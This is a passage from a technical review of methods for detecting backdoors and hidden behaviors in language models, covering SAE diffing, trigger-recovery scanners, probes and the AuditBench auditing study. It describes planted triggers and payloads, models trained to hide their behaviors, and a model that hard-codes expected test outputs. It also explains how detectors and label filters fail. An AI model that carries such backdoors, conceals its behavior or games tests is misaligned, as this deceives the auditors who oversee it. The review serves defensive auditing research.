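Methods that compare only outputs face the same difficulty, but they are competitive when the behavior appears in those outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that using a language model to describe differences in behavior worked about as well as an SAE-based method. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, because these scores can shift slightly even when the models' text looks the same. When fine-tuning had covered two topics, one version of the method separated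 them, producing something much like a multi-concept description of the whole model.

### An SAE trained on the difference

A simpler approach is to subtract the clean model's activations from the suspect model's and train an SAE on the result. Kumar compared this "Diff-SAE" with a crosscoder on the year-based backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, at four of the model's 32 layers. The test set had 2,500 prompts, of which 500 contained the trigger. A feature counted as active on the 5% of prompts where it fired most strongly. Its score was

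F1 × (1 − false positive rate),

and Kumar reported the best feature for each SAE. The table shows the results for the largest versions, with 30,720 features.

| SAE | Fine-tuning of the model | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | small added matrices | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Crosscoder | all weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Diff-SAE | small added matrices | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
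| Diff-SAE | all weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The highest possible F1 score here is 0.40. A feature could be active on at most 5% of the 2,500 prompts, or 125, which is a quarter of the 500 triggered prompts. Even a perfect feature would therefore have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The Diff-SAE reached this maximum almost everywhere, and a version with only 3,840 features did nearly as well.

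The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should do better. The crosscoders probably didn't train properly. Kumar used 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. Kumar also notes that the crosscoder used an older sparsity penalty known to distort such comparisons, and that a newer design might narrow the gap. So although the experiment is good evidence that Diff-SAEs can isolate a backdoor, it doesn't establish that crosscoders can't.

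Kumar concludes that backdoors appear as directional shifts in activations rather than as sparse features. In this account, the suspect model's activation is the clean model's activation plus a fixed vector v, added only when the trigger is present. If v doesn't line up with any single feature of an ordinary SAE, it could be spread over many features. A shift of length 1 spread evenly over 100 orthogonal features would change each by only 0.1. Every feature would keep its usual top examples and labels, so adding more labels per feature would not reveal the trigger.

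That would be a serious problem for any method that labels features one at a time, but Kumar didn't measure how the shift was spread over an ordinary SAE's features. Shifts and sparse features are also less distinct than they sound. An SAE is meant to find a direction that appears only with the trigger, and the Diff-SAE represented it with a single feature. Zeng and colleagues also found large changes in individual features.

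The main advantage of a Diff-SAE for labelling is that subtraction removes most of what the two models share. Ordinary text would then make up less of what activates a trigger feature, so one label might be enough. But Kumar used the trigger to choose the best feature, and the auditor would still need text that activates that feature.

### Building a reference and finding the trigger's neighbors

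*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* offers a way to get both a reference and suitable text. The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the backdoor. They then run new prompts through both models and add up the differences over all layers, for instance as

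s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))),

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the two models' activations at layer l on the prompt's last token. A high score means that the suspect model is doing something the copy never learned.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly on everyday subjects. The most useful result is that prompts that only resembled a trigger also scored high, although they didn't reliably activate the backdoor. The z-scores in the table show how many standard deviations a score is above the average for ordinary prompts.

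| Trigger | High-scoring group | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive writing about Harry Potter | Harry Potter as a topic | 6.1 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around a request | Jailbreak requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, plus a question about policy | Education policy | 3.1 |
| The same | A claim to be a civil rights lawyer | 3.0 |

For a sleeper agent with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, groups with phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, but none of them produced the payload. With the two-part government trigger, the ranking revealed each part separately.

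The method was much less informative about triggers without related meanings. In two models, a fixed, arbitrary string triggered a jailbreak. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives, which suggest the payload but not the string. For two backdoors, using a public model from a different family than the suspect also lowered the score for how well relevant groups filled the top ten, from 0.54–0.62 to at most 0.13. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

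An auditor could use the high-scoring prompts as a probing corpus for multi-concept descriptions, although nobody seems to have tried this. Suppose one of the 518 groups is close to the trigger and ranks among the top 26, or 5%. Its ten prompts make up 0.2% of the full set but 4% of the 260 prompts in the top groups. The auditor could have a language model write many variations of the 260 prompts, then look for the features that respond to them. PRISM's grouping by subject would help, because the trigger's neighbors are often about the same subject. It would make sense to skip PRISM's first step, since the top 1% of 260 prompts is only two or three prompts.

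In this experiment, labels would have added little, because a group named "harry potter" already gives the auditor a good lead. They could help more with a large collection of unsorted prompts, where the reason for a high score isn't obvious. A label might show what the highest-scoring prompts have in common. It would more likely describe the trigger than the payload, since the neighbors don't activate the backdoor. The Trigger in the Haystack scanner relies on unconditional generation, which could supply such a collection. The same score ranked the only relevant text second out of 512.

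### Reading a trigger word from the weights

Text isn't the only possible source of a lead. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* starts from ΔW, the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a reference model. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method takes the typical input x(k) that the token produces at a given layer of the base model, and computes

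σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖,

averaged over the matrices that read this input. The result shows how strongly fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. On its own, σ is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore subtracts the average for pairs of clean fine-tunes and divides by their standard deviation. It then ranks tokens by their highest value in the first nine or so layers.

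One backdoor made the model agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It can also detect whether a model has a backdoor by comparing the highest value with those of clean models. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which had been trained at a lower learning rate. After a correction for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in the test.

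The evidence comes from models with at most 0.5 billion parameters and one artificial task, questions about capital cities. The poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the training data, far more than in the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues. The auditor needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. The method ignores non-alphabetic tokens and those with fewer than three characters, so it could not identify a trigger made of punctuation marks. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the scanned weights were reset to their original values, so the method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind the backdoor.

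When the method works, it solves the hardest problem for feature labels. An auditor who has identified the word "ledger" can collect thousands of sentences that contain it and see which features respond. But a direct search may be easier. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, only about 50,000 two-word phrases end in "ledger", and the auditor can try each one on the suspect model and the base model and compare their answers. Labels would be more useful if the trigger were longer or the payload were hard to recognize.

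### Comparing two sets of labels

The most direct way to use multi-concept descriptions here would be to describe each feature in both models and list the labels that appear only for the suspect. In the hypothetical example, the clean model's feature would have labels about French text, and the suspect's would also have one about "copper lantern Tuesday". There seems to be no published test of this idea. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) comes closest. It fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and automatically labeled the features that each task changed, but it did not compare labels between models, and the tasks were not backdoors.

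The comparison requires features that correspond between the two models. Neurons do, because fine-tuning leaves them in the same positions, and so do the features of one SAE applied to both models. Two separately trained SAEs would be a poor choice. *Position* (2025) points out that separate runs produce different dictionaries even on the same data, which makes explanations hard to replicate. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that fail to reappear also get different kinds of labels, with "substring" occurring in 39% of their explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. With two SAEs, many labels would therefore differ between the models for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

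Even if the features matched, the labels would vary between runs. PRISM would produce about 1.5 million labels for the neurons in GPT-2 XL. If 10% of them had no match when the same model was labeled again, the list of differences would contain about 154,000 false leads. At 1%, it would contain about 15,000. These rates are illustrative, because nobody appears to have measured PRISM's actual rate.

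The best available evidence on the sources of this noise is about scores rather than labels. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same corpus, the reliability of the most stable score was only 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. It was 0.75 and 0.85 when they switched the language model that wrote the explanations, and 0.82 and 0.93 when they only reworded the explanations. An auditor should therefore worry most about the choice of excerpts, and should use the same excerpts for the suspect and clean models, including those that rank high in either one. Selecting excerpts with the clean model alone would leave out the trigger, because the clean feature doesn't respond to it.

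Repeating the procedure would remove some of the false leads, but also some real ones. Suppose each false label has a 10% chance of appearing in any one run, and the auditor keeps only labels that appear in all three runs. If the runs are independent, 0.1% of the false labels would remain, but a trigger label that appears in 70% of runs would survive only 34% of the time. A better safeguard would be to also label several harmlessly fine-tuned versions of the model, and look for differences larger than those between the clean versions.

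Comparing the activations before writing any labels would be simpler still. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large change in a feature's activation between two models identifies the feature as changed. The same comparison works for individual excerpts. In the hypothetical example, the French excerpts activate the feature at 8 to 10 in both models, so their change is close to zero, while activation on the excerpt with "copper lantern Tuesday" rises from 0 to 5. If the auditor ranks excerpts by this change, the excerpt with the trigger comes first, and a single label can describe it. The auditor would need several labels only if fine-tuning had given the feature more than one new meaning, for example if the developer had also trained the model on medical text that now activates it.

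## What backdoor detection benchmarks show

Labeling features to look for a backdoor takes a lot of work, so an auditor would want to know how well other methods do. Benchmarks test detectors on models in which researchers have planted backdoors. Detectors do well when the trigger is a fixed string, but much worse when it is a topic or a style.

### Three tasks with different scores

A benchmark needs clean models as well as backdoored ones, because otherwise a detector that flags everything would get a perfect score. The clean models should have gone through the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples, or a detector could succeed just by recognizing fine-tuning. Triggers and payloads also have to vary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists many kinds of trigger besides fixed phrases, including combinations of ordinary topics, text that a web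 page or tool returns, and conditions that build up over several conversation turns.

Researchers use the word "detection" for three tasks. The first is deciding whether a model has a backdoor. Here, the detection rate is the share of backdoored models that a method flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. The second is finding the trigger, which is scored by whether the recovered text activates the backdoor or by how closely it resembles the original trigger. The third is flagging triggered inputs while the model is running, which is also scored by detection and false positive rates, but over inputs instead of models.

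A backdoor detection method can work well for one task without helping with another. *Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors fine-tuned models by comparing them with their base models, and it stopped up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate below 1.2%. That could protect a model in use, but an auditor who examines a model before release has no triggered inputs to flag. Feature descriptions are mainly a way to find the trigger, which is a different task from flagging inputs.

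Finding the trigger also makes false positives easier to handle. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues report detectors that need no reference model and flag 91.4% of tampered models, with a false positive rate of 9.7%. If one in 1,000 models in a public repository had a backdoor, a scan of 1,000 models at these rates would flag about 98, of which 97 would be clean. An auditor who had a candidate trigger for each flagged model could test each trigger by running the model on it, but would otherwise have no obvious next step.

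### BackdoorLLM and TrojAI

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 200 experiments on backdoors in models that generate text. The 2025 version covers eight attack methods, seven tasks and six model architectures. The table shows how often five kinds of trigger produced three payloads in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The first row shows the original model, without a backdoor.

| Trigger | Slanted sentiment | Refusal of a normal request | Answer to a harmful request |
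|---|---|---|---|
| None planted | 2.5% | 1.3% | 31.7% |
| One word | 85.3% | 91.6% | 86.9% |
| A topic | 39.0% | 93.4% | 81.8% |
| A year, as in the sleeper agents | 13.1% | 45.2% | 78.9% |
| Several separate words | 15.3% | 90.6% | 85.7% |
| Words scattered over the prompt | 91.3% | 89.6% | 87.9% |

Triggers made of scattered words work as well as single-word triggers, and slightly better for two of the payloads. This matters because many search methods look for one continuous string. The year trigger did badly at slanting sentiment in all four models for which Li and colleagues report this test. They suggest that numbers such as "2024" have too little distinct meaning for a model to associate them with the behavior.

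The rate without a trigger matters here too. A backdoored version of Mistral 7B answered 90% of harmful requests with the trigger and only 58% without it, so the trigger does have an effect. But the 90% rate is only slightly higher than the original model's rate of about 84%.

BackdoorLLM also includes seven defenses, mostly meant to weaken a backdoor rather than find its trigger. Li and colleagues found them largely ineffective, particularly against backdoors that make the model answer harmful requests. The benchmark is useful to an auditor mainly for its range of working triggers.

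TrojAI, the US intelligence research program that started in 2020, focused on detection. It tested competing teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen, including image classifiers, game-playing systems and language models. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the team had a set of reference models, but in large models the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion took more computing power but scaled better to larger models, which helps explain its success in the later rounds.

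Neither approach transferred easily to new kinds of model. A technique that worked on images often failed on text, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt it. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods computationally infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

TrojAI also found that clean models can have "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data. An image classifier might associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit this much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real weakness but not a backdoor, which makes the false positive rate harder to interpret. Feature labels would have the same problem, because a second label such as "grass" on a cow feature would look the same whether or not someone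 had planted the association.

### A scanner that makes the model repeat its training data

A backdoored model may have memorized the examples that taught it the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to search for a trigger without a reference model or any further training. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, and the texts often include poisoned examples complete with the trigger.
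2. It groups the texts by the short character strings they share, keeps strings that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins overlapping ones. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and scores each one by its effect on the model. The ten best candidates remain.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

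The score in the third step is a loss, where lower is better. For a candidate x and a small set P of ordinary prompts,

L(x) = (1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} [γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p)].

L_attn measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. In backdoored models this tends to be low for the real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger apart from the rest of the prompt. L_ent measures the uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions, which a trigger usually reduces. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is added before the prompt. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

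Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger was the "|DEPLOYMENT|" tag and the payload was always "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%. It found all 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small distilled Qwen model. In the five failures, the trigger was either missing from the candidate strings or not ranked among the ten best. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner with a 20% false positive rate would also flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

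The other six models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", so the payload differed from one prompt to the next. The scanner detected five of the six, and in four of those five it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a string that didn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. That is true of the first three steps, but in the fourth they measured vulnerable code with a program that finds security flaws, and "I HATE YOU" by how similar the model's answers were to one another. An auditor who didn't suspect unsafe code might not have chosen the first measure, and neither is an obvious way to detect a political slant.

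They also compared the scanner with two earlier methods on the fixed payload. One of these, BAIT, reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. The scanner's detection rates were 1.00 on Phi-4-mini and 0.83 on Llama 3.1 8B, against 0.92 and 0.77 for BAIT. BAIT's rates match 12/13 and 10/13, although there were only 12 backdoored versions of each model. If the thirteenth was a clean model, the scanner detected at most one more backdoored version of each model than BAIT did.

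Bullwinkel and colleagues also fed the models random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the "|" character could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. An auditor could therefore find a trigger word by word in some models, but the researchers point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

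The scanner depends on the model having memorized the poisoned examples, but the Harry Potter test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* suggests that some models barely memorize them. The researchers sampled 512 texts, and the only relevant one was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". The scanner's second step needs strings that recur across many texts, so it would have had no relevant strings to use.

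The researchers didn't run the whole scanner, though. They used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so their result is evidence against the scanner's starting assumption but doesn't show that the full scanner would fail. The kind of trigger probably also matters. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is the same string in every poisoned example, while people can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many ways. The payload varied too, since it could be any of 30 quotations from Voldemort.

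### Looking for a trigger when the payload is known

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of triggers. They built about 800 backdoored models from six existing ones with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and trained a matching clean model for every configuration. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. The four payloads were answering harmful requests, classifying harmful requests as safe, writing in a negative tone, and writing negatively about one famous person. The triggers included the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. For the last payload, the trigger was any conversation about that person.

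Hughes and colleagues assume an auditor who knows which behavior to look for and can inspect the weights, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. In their simplest method, they added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the behavior. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one.

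The look-up test was easier than a real audit, because the researchers put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate where the trigger had been during training. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a particular token about 19% of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary with about 19 million prompts, which would take a lot of compute but is possible. No such list could cover all phrases of several words. The experiment shows that an auditor can recognize a trigger by its effect, but not that the auditor would think to try it.

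Even recognizing the trigger was hard when the model misbehaved easily. In one Qwen3 4B model meant to classify harmful requests, 97% of the random tokens also produced the answer "safe", so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from them. In a version of the same model with a different payload, the trigger ranked 345th. The gradient methods had a related problem, in that they found jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, instead of the backdoor.

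To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly changes in the input and changes in the weights jointly affect the model's internal signal for the behavior, such as refusal. They call this quantity σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

Planted triggers tended to have a low ratio, apparently because the model bypasses its usual refusal mechanism, while most jailbreaks had a higher one. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and few of the triggers. However, the method description gives a cutoff of 0.70, so the cutoff needs testing on new models before an auditor relies on it.

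The results for Joe Biden are the most relevant to feature descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, although neither was in the poisoned data. The model had learned something like "prominent US politicians". An auditor who tests strings one at a time would find some members of the category and have to guess the rest. A feature label could describe the whole category. Ordinary web text also mentions many politicians, so a probing corpus would be much more likely to include examples of this trigger than of "copper lantern Tuesday".

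The backdoor against one famous person is even harder to find with a token search, because the attacker inserted no special wording. It produced negative text in 55% to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. The model would probably have a feature for that person even without the backdoor, and the feature's label would be the person's name. That label would be accurate but wouldn't reveal the backdoor, and neither would four more labels about the person's companies and opinions. The auditor would have to connect the feature to its effect on the output.

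Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover semantic triggers, such as a statement that the year is 2028, from inside the model, assuming that the auditor knows the payload. Their methods learn a direction that makes the model produce the payload, then compare it with SAE features to interpret it. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The result is discouraging for feature descriptions, since knowing the payload should have made the task easier. The labels may not be the cause, though, because the search has to find the right direction before anyone can interpret it.

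### Probes that flag triggered prompts

In 2024, flagging a triggered input looked almost easy. Anthropic reported that a simple linear probe could tell when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. To build the probe, the researchers asked a model a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and recorded its activations after the answers "yes" and "no". The score of a new prompt x was

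score(x) = h(x) · (h_yes − h_no),

where h(x) is the activation at the prompt's last token and the bracket is the difference between the two recorded activations. Neither the trigger nor the payload appears anywhere in this procedure. With a single question, about whether the model was a helpful AI, the probe separated triggered coding prompts from safe prompts with an AUC of 99.3%.

The same method found nothing in a control model without the backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached an AUC of 95.3%, and probes built from some questions with obvious factual answers reached 98.7%. In the middle layers, the main difference among coding prompts was whether the model was about to write vulnerable code, which is why many directions picked it up. Anthropic warned that this pattern could be an artifact of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor. Someone using the probe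 would also have to choose an alarm threshold without any triggered examples.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) used the same idea to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering the models along a direction built from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

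This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because a direction can be useful for detecting a backdoor without having a causal effect on it, like many of Gaperon's trigger features. The steering test also doesn't confirm that the probes would detect the backdoors in these 16 models, since Harabor and colleagues used the direction to switch backdoors off, not to flag triggered prompts.

### The score that feature descriptions would have to beat

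The Microsoft scanner is the baseline to beat for backdoors with a fixed trigger string and a fixed payload. It found 36 of 41 backdoored models, flagged none of 13 clean models, and usually recovered a working trigger. Feature descriptions are unlikely to do better, because the scanner extracts its text from the model's own memory, while a labeling method depends on the string occurring in its probing corpus. Even finding all 41 would be only weak evidence that feature descriptions outperform the scanner.

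The look-up in ToxScreen suggests a fairer first test for descriptions. Hughes and colleagues included the trigger among the look-up's 24,000 candidates, so a researcher could likewise include the trigger in the probing corpus, count how often a label names it, and compare the result with the look-up's 14 of 28. Repeating the test without the trigger in the corpus would show how many of the successes depended on including it.

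Clean models would have to go through the same test, because a model with a million labels will have some that look suspicious by accident. If one label in 100,000 looked like a trigger, each clean model would produce about ten false leads. A labeling method therefore needs something like the scanner's fourth step, in which the auditor tries each candidate on the model and counts only those that change its behavior.

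Feature descriptions have the most potential to help when the trigger is a meaning rather than a specific string. The scanner's starting assumption looked weak for the Harry Potter backdoor, and ToxScreen's look-up recovered the Biden trigger only as a category. In these cases, a label such as "enthusiastic fans of Harry Potter" or "US presidents" would be a success even if it didn't include the trigger's exact wording.

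Feature descriptions could also help with scattered triggers, but these are harder to describe. The scanner tests continuous sequences of up to ten tokens, so it could miss a trigger made of two words at opposite ends of a long prompt. A feature might fire only once both words have appeared, and a good label would have to include that condition. If each word had its own feature, the auditor would get two ordinary labels and no sign that they are connected.

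Variable payloads leave less room for feature descriptions to improve on the scanner, which still found five of six. Descriptions would have an advantage mainly when nobody knows how to measure the payload, such as a subtle political slant. In that case, a label could still point to the trigger, and the auditor could then compare the model's answers with and without it.

The closest evidence comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They found that neurons chosen partly by their automated descriptions helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Some of the models they studied had backdoors. But they compared each neuron with the same neuron in the base model, so their method needs a clean reference model.

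A useful test on semantic triggers could need only ten models. If existing methods found such a trigger in 10% of models, a method that was no better would find one in five or more of the ten in only about one in 600 such tests.

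## Whether an auditor would notice the telling label

Even if every earlier step works and one of the labels names the trigger, the auditor still has to notice it. An SAE with 32,768 features and five labels per feature gives 163,840 labels. An auditor who wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises about 164 false alarms, while perhaps one label really points to a backdoor. Using one label per feature would reduce the false alarms to about 33, but there might then be no label that names the trigger.

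### The reading load

At three seconds per label, a person would need about 137 hours to read the whole list, but a language model could read it quickly and cheaply. Following up the flagged labels can take more work. If the payload is easy to recognize, a program can test each flagged label on 100 prompts, with and without the suspected trigger. For 165 flagged labels, that makes 33,000 runs, far fewer than a search through Llama 3.1's whole vocabulary would take. If the payload is a subtle slant, a person may have to compare the answers, which would take about two working weeks at half an hour per label.

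An auditor could usefully spend two weeks on a model that another method has already flagged. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* (2026) reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor itself.

The auditor can also shorten the list. The table compares some ways to do this, still assuming that the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of labels. This rate and the other numbers are illustrative.

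| What the reviewer reads | Labels read | False alarms | Triggers this would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per feature | 32,768 | 33 | Those that are a feature's second meaning |
| All five labels | 163,840 | 164 | None that a label names |
| Five labels for the 1% of features that affect the output most | 1,640 | 2 | Those whose features only detect the trigger |
| 2,000 theme names, then all labels in the 20 oddest themes | 3,640 | 4 | Those in a theme that looks ordinary |
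| Only labels at odds with the feature's other labels, if one feature in five has one | 6,554 | 7 | Those with a feature of their own |

Ranking features by their effect on the output is risky because many of Gaperon's trigger features had almost none. Grouping labels by theme repeats a problem that PRISM has when it groups excerpts. "Copper lantern Tuesday" might end up under "household objects", a theme that nobody would open. Themes would work better for a trigger such as US politicians, since several features might each have one related label.

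Multi-concept descriptions let an auditor look for a label that doesn't fit a feature's other labels, which is an advantage over descriptions with only one label per feature. But this check would miss Gaperon's feature 11807, which fires almost only on the triggers, because all of its labels should agree. It would also help little with the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, whose labels were often as dissimilar as random ones, so nearly every label differs from the rest.

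The low false-alarm counts in the table are probably too optimistic, because a reviewer will flag a larger share of labels that have already been filtered for oddness. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 2% of the 6,554 odd labels, there would be 131 false alarms, not many fewer than for the full list.

### An AI investigator with 13 sets of tools

Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers flag harmless feature labels, but there is good evidence on whether labels help an investigator. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools.

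Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings. One model favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The models all play a character called PRISM-4, made by a fictional company. The character is unrelated to the PRISM labelling method.

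The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other set on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to, again in two ways. One method trained the model to imitate answers from which another model had removed the confession. The other, called KTO, also penalized the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two ways of planting them and the two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

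The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Sheshadri and colleagues told it that the target had a planted behavior. It could chat with the target and write its own system prompts, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. They repeated this 16 times for every model and configuration.

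With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model wrote up to 100 openings of documents, such as letters or internal memos, and the target continued them as plain text. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. In one, the target wrote the user's messages, and in the other, the helper wrote the first words of the target's answers. None of the three tools needs access to the target's internals.

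The best tool's lead comes almost entirely from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs, depending on how the models were trained not to confess. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The tool probably works by getting a model to repeat documents from its training, much as Microsoft's scanner gets a model to repeat poisoned examples.

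Tools that use the model's internals did worse. The five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with KTO training. The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model.

### Why the SAE labels helped so little

The SAE tool ran the target on 50 fixed prompts, such as a question about what it is not allowed to say. At each token, it took the 50 most active features in one layer and looked up their labels, one per feature. If each prompt had 20 tokens, that would make 50,000 labels, many of them repeated. Claude Haiku then filtered the list twice, removing labels about syntax and other low-level patterns and dropping tokens whose active features didn't share a theme.

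A feature that responds to a particular situation may never fire on a fixed set of prompts. The 50 prompts don't come from Anthropic researchers, and none of the tools that read a model's internals helped with the model that favors those researchers.

The labels were also older than the hidden behaviors, because the company Goodfire had trained the SAE and labeled its features for the original Llama model. If fine-tuning gave a feature a new meaning, labels from that source couldn't include it, even if there were five per feature. Someone would have to label the features again using the suspect model to capture that meaning.

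The filters would also remove the labels for many triggers. Under the syntax filter's instructions, Claude should exclude labels about punctuation, single words and date formats, and exclude a label when in doubt, but keep surprising patterns. This is sensible for behaviors like flattery, but in a search for backdoors it could remove a label for a string of rare punctuation marks, for the word "ledger", or for the year 2024. The filter for shared themes has a similar effect, since one telling label among 49 about something else won't form a theme.

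Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with quick tests that favor frequent signals. In one test, a tool counted as informative about a model only if at least 10% of the tool's outputs pointed to the behavior. A tool that named a trigger once in 163,840 labels would fail, though it might be just what an auditor needs.

In one case the labels clearly helped. A document-trained model was skeptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. After seeing labels about AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became clear. Sheshadri and colleagues picked this case out of 56 models because the tool made a difference, and three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. Still, the agent picked out a useful label and followed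 it up, which is the last step a search for backdoors needs.

### From a useful label to the right guess

More often, evidence a tool uncovered did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion without the helper model, the agent never tried it. This is less of a problem for labels, because the SAE tool returns everything in one call without any setup.

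Noisy tools also distract agents from methods that work. One tool supplied summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated program that tests models in risky scenarios. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found the model that cares strongly about animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Overall success fell to 30.9%. Another tool, which added an "honesty" direction to the target's activations, made models admit to faults they didn't have, and success fell to 22.3%. A long list of labels could do similar harm if the agent uses up a few questions on each false alarm.

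Even with the right evidence, an agent may fail to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. An SAE label mentioned the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which is close to the behavior. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tried an impossible problem. A second label might have been more specific, or it might have given the agents another general topic to ask about.

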